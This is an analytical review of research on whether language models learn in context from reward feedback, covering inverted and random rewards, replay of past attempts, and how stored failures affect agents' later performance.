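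This calculation accounts only for the choice of test queries. A second run of the whole process would produce different early guesses and therefore a different memory. The commands that Monea and colleagues list for their main experiments all use a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, so those experiments don't measure how much results would vary from run to run. The large effects appear on two datasets, so luck is an unlikely explanation for them, but the smaller differences need to be tested with repeated runs.

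That caution applies especially to the condition with 10% of the feedback inverted. The inversion lowered the final score on Banking77 by 6.4 points but made no real difference on CLINC150, where the noisy run got two more test queries right than the clean one. One possible reason is that the same error rate does more damage when the model is usually wrong. At an accuracy of 17.2%, 15.5% of all answers are correct and praised (0.9 × 17.2%), while 8.3% are wrong and praised (0.1 × 82.8%), so about 35% of the praised answers are wrong. That share is 25% at CLINC150's starting accuracy of 24.6%, and 7% at an accuracy of 58%. A model that improved despite the early errors would therefore receive increasingly reliable praise, even though the error rate had not changed.

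The feedback matters more here than in the experiments of Kwon and colleagues. They had models attempt the same problem repeatedly and found that flipping or removing the reward barely changed the models' performance curve.

### How a model could improve without feedback

The domain effect is 11 to 20 points even though the memory contains only queries and the model's own answers, most of them wrong. Seeing the category names may help a little, but the model's guesses may also contain more information together than any single guess does.

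Suppose that for queries about one kind of problem, the model chooses the right category 30% of the time and each of seven wrong ones 10% of the time. Among 50 past guesses on such queries, about 15 would be the right category and about 5 would be each of the others. A model that copied the most common answer would nearly always be right. It would need to recognise which past queries resembled the new one, but it would not need feedback.

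The same habit would reduce accuracy where the model's most common answer was wrong. If it usually misclassified a declined withdrawal as a declined payment, that mistake would accumulate in the prompt and become more likely. Overall accuracy would still rise if the most common answer was right for enough kinds of query. The ablations can't confirm that this happened, but they are consistent with it, because accuracy could still rise this way with the feedback removed or inverted.

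Whether a model still learns from inverted feedback depends on its semantic prior. The model favours the right category before it has seen any feedback because a category name such as "declined_cash_withdrawal" resembles what the customer wrote. The improvement should disappear without that resemblance.

### Categories with meaningless names

Monea and colleagues tested this by replacing the category names with labels such as "label_1234". From the unchanged queries, the model could still recognize that two customers had the same problem, but not which number belonged to that problem. Models still learned the task when given rewards, but Monea and colleagues report no learning without them.

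This control is stronger than an ordinary comparison with removed feedback, because simple probability rules out any benefit from the memory's other contents. Let c be the correct category of a query, σ(c) the meaningless name that the experimenters assigned to it, and a the model's answer. If they assign K names at random and the model receives no feedback, then nothing in its prompt depends on the assignment. Its answer is therefore independent of σ, and

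P(a = σ(c)) = 1/K.

For 77 categories, this is 1.3%, and for 150 it is 0.7%. The result holds for any model, no matter how much it knows about banking or how it uses its earlier answers. Even if a model grouped the queries perfectly and gave each group its own name, on average only one of the 77 names would match. A single run might have two or three matches, or none, by chance. Accuracy well above that level has to come from the reward, since nothing else connects the queries to their assigned names.

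Monea and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures omit the runs in which the model didn't learn, so readers can't see how flat those curves were or how many such runs there were. For runs with the feedback removed, the omission matters less than it would in most experiments, because 1/K is the expected result for any model. A large improvement in those runs would have suggested that the correct labels had leaked or that the code had an error. The informative finding is that models did learn when the reward was present.

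But this experiment doesn't show that the model understands the feedback, because the reward can also affect the model by determining which examples it sees. Naive prompts, which contain both successes and failures, produced no learning with the meaningless names. The model learned with the methods that keep only successes. In those, the program has already used the reward to select correct pairs, and the model can learn from them as it would from worked examples labelled "foo" and "bar", even without the praise.

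The failure of Naive prompts doesn't show the opposite either. A model that guesses among 77 meaningless names will be right about six or seven times in its first 500 queries, so a Naive prompt mixes those few successes with more than 490 failures. To benefit, the model has to find a success that resembles the current query and ignore many wrong pairings, some of which may resemble it more closely. Even a model that understood "Good job!" might fail to do this. The Naive+ and Stochastic methods remove the failures, which makes the first few successes easier to find.

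The experiments with meaningless names show that reward can cause learning in the combined system of the model and the program that builds its prompts. The runs with ordinary names and both kinds of episode are the evidence that the model itself responds to the feedback, because in those runs the program does not use reward to choose what goes in the prompt.

### Why failures taught the model so little

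The model gained much less from being told that it was wrong. When Monea and colleagues kept only the failures, accuracy hardly changed. Adding failures to a memory of successes lowered the final score from 66.0% to 45.8% on Banking77 and from 81.4% to 58.2% on CLINC150. In their abstract, they attribute such results to "fundamental limitations in their implicit reasoning about errors".

Some of this follows from the task, since a failure excludes only one of the 77 categories. But failures can still be useful over a long run. In 10,000 banking queries, each category comes up about 130 times if the categories are equally common. A learner that never repeated a mistake on the same kind of query would need at most 76 failures per category to eliminate every wrong answer. It would need far fewer if it also used the category names, because most queries have only a handful of plausible answers.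 On CLINC150, each category comes up only about 67 times, which is too few to eliminate 149 alternatives one at a time, but the names would again narrow the choice.

Failures can also hurt performance if the model copies them, since only the feedback distinguishes them from correct pairs. In the Banking77 run with both kinds of episode, the model was still getting more than half of its test queries wrong at the end, so the stream was adding many wrong pairings to its memory. A model that made limited use of the feedback would copy some of them. This would explain why filtering out the failures helped more than labelling them accurately. However, removing failures also changes how many episodes each prompt contains, which could account for some of the difference.

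Conventional algorithms can learn these tasks from the same yes-or-no rewards. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, compared Monea and colleagues' method with several such algorithms on Banking77 and the TREC tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One of the algorithms, LinUCB, takes each query as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every category, LinUCB keeps a linear formula that predicts the reward from those numbers. It adds a bonus for categories whose predictions are still uncertain, then chooses the category with the highest total. LinUCB is designed to learn from its mistakes, since a failure lowers the predicted reward for that category on similar queries.

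Berdica and colleagues found that such numerical methods often matched or beat the language models when the categories were similar in meaning, at a fraction of the cost. LinUCB's results depended on the length of the embeddings. With 2 to 16 numbers per query, it learned fast but stopped improving at a low accuracy, while with as many as 768 it learned more slowly but reached a higher accuracy. LinUCB treats the categories as numbered options and doesn't use their names, much like a language model that sees only labels such as "label_1234". Yes-or-no rewards are therefore evidently enough to learn the task, at least with the exploration bonus that LinUCB uses and Naive prompts lack. Berdica and colleagues did not invert or remove the feedback, so their comparison can't show how much of the language models' accuracy came from the reward.

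Language models can make some use of wrong answers when the right ones accompany them. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight worked examples of mathematics problems. In one version, each example had only a correct solution. In another, each had an incorrect solution followed by a correct one, both labelled, with no explanation of the error. On average, the models did better with the pairs. Llama 3 70B, for example, solved 48.4% of a set of competition-level problems with the pairs and 43.9% with only correct solutions.

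The benefit varied by model and task. The smaller model Command R solved 60.5% of a set of grade-school problems when shown paired correct and incorrect solutions and 63.1% when shown only the correct ones, but the pairs made it much better at judging whether someone else's solution was right. Alazraki and colleagues showed every model the correct solution to each example, so it could compare the two solutions and find the mistake. In the banking task, the model isn't told the right category when it fails, so it would have to work it out from many separate failures.

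## Does a model still improve on repeated attempts when its scores are flipped or random?

Song and colleagues had language models attempt tasks repeatedly, with scores for their attempts, and concluded that the models carry out reinforcement learning while in use. Kwon and colleagues ran the most direct test of that conclusion so far, by having a model attempt the same task up to 50 times under different reward conditions. The model did much better with past attempts in its prompt than without them, and it did about as well when the rewards were random or missing as when they were accurate. Flipped rewards lowered performance slightly on programming tasks but left most of the improvement. However, the statistical tests are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the reward, and the results for individual tasks suggest that the reward matters more than the averages indicate.

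### Programming problems and science experiments

Two of the three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) consist of Python programming problems. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes both. In HumanEval+, the model completes a function, given its opening line and a description of what it should do. MBPP+ contains short problems that entry-level programmers should be able to solve. Each benchmark adds many unit tests to an older set of problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, which introduced HumanEval+, reports an 80-fold increase in tests, which exposed many faulty programs that the original tests had missed. The extra tests also make the reward more precise, because the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. With three tests there are only four possible scores, but with hundreds, a program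 that fails on one odd input scores higher than one that fails on many.

The third benchmark is ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science with ten connected locations and 30 types of task. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The player finds the fork in the kitchen, carries it to the workshop, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, and checks whether the bulb lights. The player then puts the fork in a blue box if it conducts and a green box if it doesn't. The simulator awards points for required steps and for 2 to 15 optional subgoals per task, such as turning on a stove. The reward for each action is the resulting change in the score, so an action that raises the score from 50 to 70 earns 20.

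In both kinds of task, the model may be able to tell good attempts from bad ones without the reward. A ScienceWorld attempt includes the simulator's descriptions of what happened, so the model could infer, for example, that a circuit worked because the bulb lit up. A stored program comes with no such description, but many of the problems are easy enough that a model might recognise a correct solution by reading it.

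### The runs and their instructions

For the main experiment, Kwon and colleagues drew 40 tasks at random from each benchmark and gave them to Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model made 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The researchers ran everything with three random seeds under five conditions: true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards, removed rewards and no context. With no context, the model starts afresh on each attempt, so its average performance should change only by chance.

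Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Qwen3.5-9B as the most capable model with fewer than 10 billion parameters at its release (*Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026). But it ranked the version that reasons in writing before it answers, often at great length. Kwon and colleagues limited the output to 32 tokens per action in ScienceWorld and 1,024 per program, and told the model to return only the action or the code. The model therefore had little or no room to compare past attempts in writing before choosing what to do.

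The instructions also differed between the benchmarks. The programming prompt introduces the earlier attempts and their test success rates but doesn't include instructions for using them. The ScienceWorld prompt includes an instruction to use memories "to avoid repeating low-return behavior and to imitate higher-return behavior", where the return is the total reward for an episode. Under flipped rewards, a model that followed this instruction would imitate its worst attempts and avoid its best ones.

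ScienceWorld prompts contained every earlier attempt, but programming prompts contained at most ten, drawn at random from the memory. At the fiftieth episode, each of the 49 earlier attempts has only a 20% chance of being in the prompt. If just one program had passed all its tests, it would usually be missing from the prompt, whatever its recorded score. Copying reduces this problem because the copies enter the memory too. If five of the 49 attempts are copies of the same program, there is a 70% chance that the prompt includes at least one. Still, the random draw probably weakens the effect of accurate scores early on, when good programs are rare.

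Kwon and colleagues also tried choosing the programs by their true rewards instead of at random. Performance was better when the prompt contained the highest-scoring programs than when it contained the lowest-scoring ones, but code outside the model chose which programs to include.

### How performance changed

With true rewards, the model clearly outperformed the no-context baseline on all three benchmarks. Replacing the true rewards with random ones changed its performance by no more than the variation between seeds. Removing the reward also made little difference, and the model still improved from episode to episode in much the same way.

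Flipped rewards lowered programming performance slightly but visibly compared with true rewards. On ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues could not distinguish the two conditions, even though the prompt included an instruction to imitate attempts with high returns. On every benchmark, performance with flipped rewards stayed well above the baseline and was closer to the true-reward result.

This is strong evidence against a model that improves only by following its scores, because such a model would have fallen to the baseline or below. The results fit a model that copies earlier attempts or evaluates them itself, perhaps with some influence from the scores. Kwon and colleagues accept that the scores have some influence, since performance with flipped rewards was slightly worse on programming and clearly worse in a further ScienceWorld experiment with verbal scores.

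However, the curves average over all 40 tasks. On any task where the attempts in the memory all had the same score, a flip had no ranking to reverse. If most tasks were like this, even a model that followed its scores closely could show only a small average loss from the flip.

### How large an effect the tests could have missed

Kwon and colleagues used paired t-tests to compare true rewards with random and with removed ones. For each task, they averaged the final episode's score over the three seeds in each condition, then subtracted one average from the other. Comparing conditions within each task keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from obscuring the effect of the reward. If d is the mean of the 40 differences and s is their standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference is

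d ± 2.02 × s / √40.

The table gives programming results in percentage points of unit tests passed and ScienceWorld results in points of the simulator's score. Final ScienceWorld scores spanned about 80 points. A positive difference means the model did better with true rewards.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | True minus random | +2.8 | −4.2 to 9.8 |
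| MBPP+ | True minus removed | +1.4 | −6.4 to 9.1 |
| HumanEval+ | True minus random | +0.5 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| HumanEval+ | True minus removed | +3.7 | −5.6 to 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | True minus random | −0.76 | −9.40 to 7.86 |
| ScienceWorld | True minus removed | +1.96 | −6.73 to 10.64 |

Every interval includes zero, and a second test based on the ranks of the differences led to the same conclusion. Kwon and colleagues say that this is not "proof of zero effect". On MBPP+, for example, true rewards might raise the pass rate by almost 10 points over random ones, or lower it by 4. The results on all three benchmarks are compatible with a 4-point loss under random rewards, the same loss as in the earlier hypothetical model that followed the scores one time in ten.

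Kwon and colleagues also argue that even the upper ends of these intervals are a small fraction of the model's total improvement over the baseline. They plot that improvement but do not state its size. The upper end for HumanEval+ without rewards is 13 points, which would be a quarter or less of the improvement only if the model finished at least 52 points above the baseline.

The table does not compare true rewards with flipped ones. That comparison would have been the most likely to reveal an effect, because flipped scores should do more damage than random ones to a model that follows its scores. The conclusion that flipping makes little difference therefore rests on the plotted curves, with no interval to show how large the loss might be.

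More data would narrow the intervals. The tests use only the last of the 50 programming episodes, or 120 of the 6,000 programs the model wrote in each condition. Averaging the last ten episodes of each run would reduce the influence of a single lucky or unlucky program, although programs from the same run tend to be similar. Adding tasks and seeds would also help and seems feasible, since Kwon and colleagues report running times of about three to five hours on a single graphics processor.

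They also tested each of the 120 tasks separately for both comparisons, making 240 tests. Only one, on a HumanEval+ problem, gave a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the reward had no effect. They attribute it to chance. But if the reward had no effect on any task, 240 well-calibrated tests should produce about 12 such results. The shortfall may have arisen because many tasks had little variation to detect, perhaps because every run solved them or none did. Tests with only three seeds can also give erratic results. If many tasks did have the same outcome in every run, they would pull the average difference towards zero, even if the scores mattered a lot on the others.

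### The same five attempts with different scores

In their fixed-memory experiment, Kwon and colleagues used the same five attempts under every reward condition. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 task-model pairs. For each pair and condition, they sampled five new programs and repeated this with three seeds.

They then sorted the pairs into three categories by comparing average pass rates:

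- *No improvement*: the model did worse with true rewards than with no context.
- *Reward-agnostic improvement*: the model did better with true rewards than with no context, but at least one of the random and flipped conditions equalled or beat the true-reward result.
- *Reward-sensitive improvement*: the model did better with true rewards than with no context, with random rewards and with flipped rewards.

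Of the 360 pairs, 213 showed no improvement, 133 showed reward-agnostic improvement and 14 showed reward-sensitive improvement. The table combines the results from both benchmarks, so each model has 60 pairs.

| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
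| GPT-5 mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |

Of the 147 pairs that improved, 9.5% were reward-sensitive, which is still low. Kwon and colleagues emphasise a figure of 3.9%, but that is a share of all pairs, most of which showed no improvement that could depend on the reward. The reward-sensitive share was also low for the three commercial models, which Kwon and colleagues ran with some reasoning before each answer, so the short outputs of Qwen3.5-9B are unlikely to be the only reason that rewards had so little effect.

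The definitions make it hard for a pair to count as reward-sensitive. Suppose a model passes 40% of the tests with no context, 80% with true rewards, 80% with random rewards and 20% with flipped rewards. Its score is 60 points lower with flipped rewards than with true ones, but the pair is still reward-agnostic because true and random rewards tie. Ties are especially likely on easy problems. If any kind of memory is enough for the model to pass every test, all the reward conditions tie at 100%.

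None of the three definitions covers a tie between true rewards and no context. Since the counts add up to 360, any such ties must be in one of the categories, most likely "no improvement". That category may therefore include problems the model always solves without a memory and problems it never solves, neither of which could show an effect of the reward.

The definitions also set no minimum size for a difference. True rewards count as the winner even if they lead by only one unit test in one program, so some pairs would fall into each category by chance. Each average comes from only 15 programs. If each program is equally likely to pass every test or none, the standard error of the average is about 13 points. The categories are therefore weak evidence about any single problem, and they don't measure how much the reward changed performance.

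This also explains how Qwen3.5-9B could improve on only 19 of its 60 problems here yet clearly beat the baseline on average in the main experiment. A few large gains can outweigh many small losses in an average, but not in a count of improved problems. The model also had many more attempts in the main experiment to find a good program and repeat it.

### Results for individual tasks as the memory grows

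Kwon and colleagues applied the same three categories to the main experiment, where each run builds its own memory, and averaged the results over the three seeds. Reward-sensitive improvement was much more common there. Its share was highest on MBPP+, where it made up half of all improvements, compared with one in eight in the fixed-memory test of the same model on the same benchmark. On ScienceWorld, 42% of the tasks fell into the reward-agnostic category.

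They conclude that most of the improvement occurs regardless of the reward, but on MBPP+ this is true of only half of the improved tasks. That the other half depend on the reward also seems to conflict with the average difference of 2.8 points between true and random rewards on that benchmark. Both can be true if true rewards led by only a little on the reward-sensitive tasks, or if they did worse than random rewards on other tasks.

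The reward may matter more here because small effects of the scores can compound over 50 episodes, while the fixed-memory test measures only one step. But the contrast could also be due to chance, since each condition had only three runs per task.

Rerunning the experiment with new seeds would help separate these explanations. True rewards should win on most of the same tasks again if the reward matters on those tasks, but on a different set of tasks if the earlier leads came from luck.

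### Other models, prompts and goals

Kwon and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Performance with true, flipped and random rewards again differed by no more than the variation between seeds. Monea and colleagues found a clear benefit from true feedback with the same model, so the choice of model can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

The open models in these experiments have 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the commercial ones are small or mid-range products. Kwon and colleagues did not test any model with more than 100 billion parameters, their threshold for "very large". They also excluded models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, which might respond quite differently.

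It is less clear how far the results extend to other prompts. Kwon and colleagues say in the abstract that rewards make little difference even when the prompt tells the model to explore, exploit or reason over them. The ScienceWorld prompt does ask the model to imitate successful episodes and reflect on which ones made progress. But they say in the limitations that they tested only standard prompts and can't rule out a format that would make a model respond more strongly to rewards.

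What a task rewards may matter more than how the prompt is worded. Unit tests reward correct programs, which the model already favours, so its own assessment of an attempt usually matches the true reward. If the reward instead favoured something the model could not predict, such as an unusual way of naming variables, its knowledge of programming would not identify the best attempts and it would have to rely on the scores. Kwon and colleagues leave such cases largely untested, but they expect that whether a reward can override a model's preferences depends on how far the rewarded behaviour is from what the model already tends to do.

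## What do models take from past attempts, if not the score?

Kwon and colleagues counted how often a model repeated programs from its memory. Showing the model a program made it more likely to write that program again, and the score beside the program changed this only slightly. The program's position in the memory and the number of copies mattered much more than the score, but only for good programs. Shuffled and broken attempts worked about as well as intact ones, while attempts at other tasks generally worked less well. In other studies, models also repeated mistakes they had just seen, so an agent that keeps its raw failures in memory risks repeating them.

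### Measuring replay

The replay experiments used a fixed memory of ten programs per task, which Qwen3.5-9B had written without a memory. Kwon and colleagues tracked two of the ten, the one with the lowest score and the one with the highest. They calculated the probability that the model gave to each of these programs, first with all ten in the prompt and then with that program left out. If C is the memory, q the description of the task, π the model and τ the program, this leave-one-out measure is

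Δ(τ) = log π(τ | q, C) − log π(τ | q, C without τ),

with both log probabilities averaged over the program's tokens. The calculation needs no sampling, because a language model assigns a probability to any text.

When the prompt contained no scores, Δ was 0.416 for the worst program and 0.162 for the best. Showing the worst program therefore made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely (e^0.416 ≈ 1.5), compared with about 1.2 times for the best program. This difference doesn't show that the model prefers to copy bad programs, because the tokens of a good program may already be close to certain, which leaves less room for an increase. Correct programs may also resemble one another, so that when one is missing, the other nine still include something close to it.

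Kwon and colleagues also had the model write 500 programs under each condition. They counted a program as a replay if it had the same syntax tree as one of the ten remembered programs, ignoring differences such as spacing. With no memory, 16.3% of the new programs matched one of the ten, because the model often writes the same solution more than once. With the ten programs in the prompt and no scores, 34.3% matched.

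This rule does not count a copy with one corrected line as a replay, so the memory may influence the model more than these figures suggest. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, counted near-copies instead. Verma had coding models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters attempt MBPP+ problems and retry after each failure. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of the retries were nearly identical to it. When the prompt left the program out and gave the problem again, 2% to 14% were nearly identical to the previous try.

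### How much the score changes replay

Kwon and colleagues then added the true scores to the memory. In another condition, they flipped the tracked program's score and left the other nine scores unchanged.

| Scores in the prompt | Δ, worst program | Δ, best program | Replay of worst | Replay of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Programs without scores | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
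| True scores | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Tracked program's score flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change is in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. True scores made the worst program less likely and the best one more likely, and flipping a program's score reversed this. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the score has about 14% as much effect as showing the program. The worst program's value differs by 0.058 between a flipped score and no score, a factor of about 1.06 per token, while the effect of showing the program is 0.416.

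But the full difference between a true score and a flipped one is 0.114, a factor of about 1.12 per token and about 27% of the effect of showing the program. This comparison is also cleaner than the one with no scores, because flipping one program's score leaves the other nine programs' scores unchanged, while the condition without scores removes those too.

Small changes in each token's probability multiply over a whole program. If each token becomes 1.12 times as likely, a 100-token program becomes more than 80,000 times as likely. Yet the worst program's replay rate rose only from 2.5% to 3.0%, presumably because most bad programs were so improbable that they stayed rare even after an increase of that size. The replay rates are therefore a better guide to how much the score changes what the model writes.

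Those rates are noisy. One extra condition in the paper's appendix sets the worst program's score to zero, and the condition's leave-one-out value matches the one for true scores to four decimal places. The worst programs had evidently scored zero already, so the two conditions had the same prompts, but their replay rates were 2.2% and 2.5%. A rise from 2.5% to 3.0% is not much larger than that difference. The appendix also gives different replay rates for the flipped condition, 3.6% for the worst program and 2.4% for the best, though these still differ from the true-score rates in the predicted direction.

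The score may matter more for the best program than one would expect from the 14% figure. The model replayed that program 3.0% of the time with true scores, but only 1.1% of the time when all ten scores were flipped and 1.0% when they were random. Both lower rates are about the same as with no memory. So flipped or random scores seem to have cancelled the effect of showing the best program, while the model replayed the worst program much more often than it did with no memory, whatever that program's score. These replays are still a small share of what the model wrote, and Kwon and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the rates.

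### Position, copies and instructions

Other changes to the memory affected the best program far more. The table gives replay rates with true scores, except in the row where all scores are zero.

| Change to the memory | Replay of worst | Replay of best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Tracked program comes first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Tracked program comes last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Five extra copies of the tracked program | 3.5% | 22.8% |
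| All scores set to zero | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Model writes a short thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

The paper reports its two largest effects inconsistently. The appendix gives 14.9% instead of 13.2% for placing the best program last. Its prose also attributes the effects of position and copying to the worst program, but the tables in both the main text and the appendix attribute them to the best one, so the prose probably has "best" and "worst" swapped.

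Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward. However, the worst program's replay rate hardly changed when it was moved to the end, or when five added copies made it six of the fifteen programs in the prompt. A model that copied whatever it saw last or most often would have repeated the worst program too. Qwen3.5-9B treated the best and worst programs differently, and the reason could be their scores, which were still accurate in these conditions, or the model's own assessment of the code. Placing the best program last with a flipped score would help to show which. If its replay rate fell from 13% to around 3%, the score would explain much of the apparent effect of position.

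Very small models seem less selective. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) had Google's Gemma2 models choose among ten buttons with different payouts, after reading a history in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the best payout so far.

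Discouraging models from repeating earlier programs had little effect. With every score set to zero, about 27% of new programs still matched one of the ten in the memory, compared with 30.5% under true scores. An instruction to "try a meaningfully different direction from the shown history" left the figure at about 30%. The instruction is a weak test because the same prompt still marked some programs as successful, and repeating a program that passes its tests is sensible.

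Writing a short thought before the program had a clearer effect on which programs the model repeated. The model then repeated the best program more than four times as often as the worst, although it repeated programs only slightly less often overall. Qwen3.5-9B could not write a thought first in the main performance tests.

### Damaged and irrelevant attempts

If the model copies from its memory, the quality of what it copies should affect how well it performs. Kwon and colleagues tested this by filling the memory with ten attempts of various kinds, some deliberately damaged, and measuring the model's average reward.

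| Contents of the memory | MBPP+, tests passed | ScienceWorld, score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts written without a memory | 25.0% | −32.5 |
| Attempts from a full run with rewards | 24.5% | −42.2 |
| The same, with the middle parts shuffled | 24.3% | −38.6 |
| The same, with pieces of two attempts spliced together | 25.1% | −39.7 |
| The same, with a random token inserted | 24.2% | – |
| Attempts at a different task | 12.2% | −43.0 |
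| Random code tokens or random valid actions | 10.2% | −68.2 |

The damage often made an attempt useless if executed. Inserting a random token caused a syntax error, and most of the spliced programs would not run. In one shuffled ScienceWorld attempt, the player picks out the same potato twice in a row. None of this damage clearly lowered the model's performance compared with the intact attempts.

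Kwon and colleagues interpret this as reliance on an attempt's surface form instead of its meaning. But the damaged attempts still contain most of their meaning. A program with one stray token is still nearly a complete solution, and a programmer could easily remove the token. Shuffled lines still show which functions and formulas the solution needs. Kwon and colleagues also suggest that in ScienceWorld the model recognises the right actions regardless of their order, which would mean that it uses the attempts' content. The spliced attempts are harder to interpret, because Kwon and colleagues write in the main text that the pieces come from different tasks, but their worked example combines two solutions to the same task.

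Attempts at a different task halved the pass rate on MBPP+, so the form of a Python program is not enough. On ScienceWorld, where tasks share many actions and objects, such attempts did about as badly as the reward-built history. Relevance mattered there only in comparison with the attempts written without a memory.

The comparison also lacks a condition with no memory, so it cannot show how much of the gap on MBPP+ comes from relevant attempts helping and how much from irrelevant ones hurting.

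Comparing the first two rows tests whether reward improves the memory over a run. If rewards led the model towards better attempts, the history of a full run should help more than ten attempts written independently. It helped no more on MBPP+, and on ScienceWorld the result was almost 10 points worse, which is about four standard errors if the five samples behind each average are independent. This is possibly because a model that keeps copying itself fills its memory with similar attempts and has less to choose from, but Kwon and colleagues did not measure how varied the attempts were.

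### What happens when an agent stores its failures

Designers of tool-using agents often keep an agent's failures in the prompt so that it won't repeat them. The replay results suggest that this can backfire, since the model was more likely to reproduce the worst program when it could see it, even when the program was shown with its true score.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found a stronger version of this in six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that used simulated office tools such as a calendar. Gumaan measured the probability of an incorrect tool call before and after the call and its error message were added to the prompt, which is close to the leave-one-out measure. Adding them multiplied the odds of each token in the call by about 2.8. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of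 the effect to the text of the call itself. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference, and adding more copies of the failed call made them even more likely to repeat it.

Failures can hurt larger models too. In *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reasoning models attempted problems after reading one or two incorrect drafts, and performance typically fell by 10% to 20%. Stating that the draft was wrong did not prevent the loss. In the Game of 24, the models' answers were closer in structure to the wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on a set of competition problems. The three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, lost at most about 6 points after reading a single wrong draft.

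Wrong answers in the prompt also influence which mistakes a model makes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered science questions, and over 75% of their wrong answers repeated an error already in the prompt. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors on a long task when their history contained more errors. Increasing model size did not solve this for models that answer without reasoning first.

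These losses are compatible with the gains that Kwon and colleagues found from showing past attempts. The memories they gave the model could contain successes to repeat, while Verma's retries, for example, always followed a failure. Verma's model with 1.5 billion parameters eventually solved 74.9% of problems when it started afresh each time, but 68.8% when it saw its failed program. Adding the test results to the failed program made no detectable difference. The gap between starting afresh and seeing the failed program shrank as models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the two approaches were statistically tied. A remembered attempt is evidently more useful when it is worth copying. Consistent with this, Monea and colleagues found that removing failures from the prompt improved accuracy.

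Removing a failed attempt restores the earlier prompt, so a model that always chooses the most probable token will make the same mistake again. In Gumaan's test of a model with half a billion parameters, deleting failed calls raised the share of failures that were exact repeats from 31% to 80%. Random sampling would avoid this, and Verma's fresh retries relied on random sampling.

A failed action may also have changed something outside the prompt. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they entered a wrong value in a planning grid, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When a note identified the error and gave the right value, 66% of subsequent entries were correct, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right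 value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The grid still held the wrong value, and the altered history gave the model no reason to correct it.

### Replacing attempts with written lessons

An agent can also record what went wrong without keeping the failed attempt. Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short description of the failure, which removed 76% of the increase in the call's probability. Simply stating that an attempt had failed worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from removing the text of the call. The description and a ban on generating the same call again both reduced repetition, but neither raised the share of tasks that the model completed.

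Kwon and colleagues tested Reflexion, in which the model reads its past attempts and writes a note on what is going wrong and what to change. With only this note in the prompt, about 12% of new programs matched one of the ten earlier ones, compared with 16.3% with no memory. With both the note and the attempts, 18% matched, compared with 30.5% for attempts and scores without a note. On ScienceWorld, Reflexion performed about as well as showing the model its raw attempts with true rewards. So copying whole attempts is probably not the only way memory can help, although Kwon and colleagues measured copying on the programming tasks and not on ScienceWorld.

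Agents also seem to benefit more from past failures when these are stored as written lessons rather than raw records. *ReasoningBank* (2025) compares three kinds of memory for agents completing tasks on a shopping website, each built first from successes alone and then from both successes and failures. Adding failures raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7% with written lessons and from 40.6% to 41.7% with raw attempts, but lowered it from 44.4% to 42.2% with stored workflows. The gain for lessons is only six more tasks out of 187, so it could be due to chance. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in recognising questions that have no valid answer. Failures were useful as a source of general principles, but memories that described past attempts worked better when they came from successes.

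But a lesson can be wrong, and a wrong one may spread the error further than a single bad attempt would. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent that follows a mistaken rule produces new attempts that reflect it, and may then derive the same rule from them. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove those attempts. Raw attempts can also pass errors on to later tasks, as *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found. But when Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared the two across three models and three sets of tasks, memories of raw attempts outperformed memories of lessons in seven of the nine combinations.

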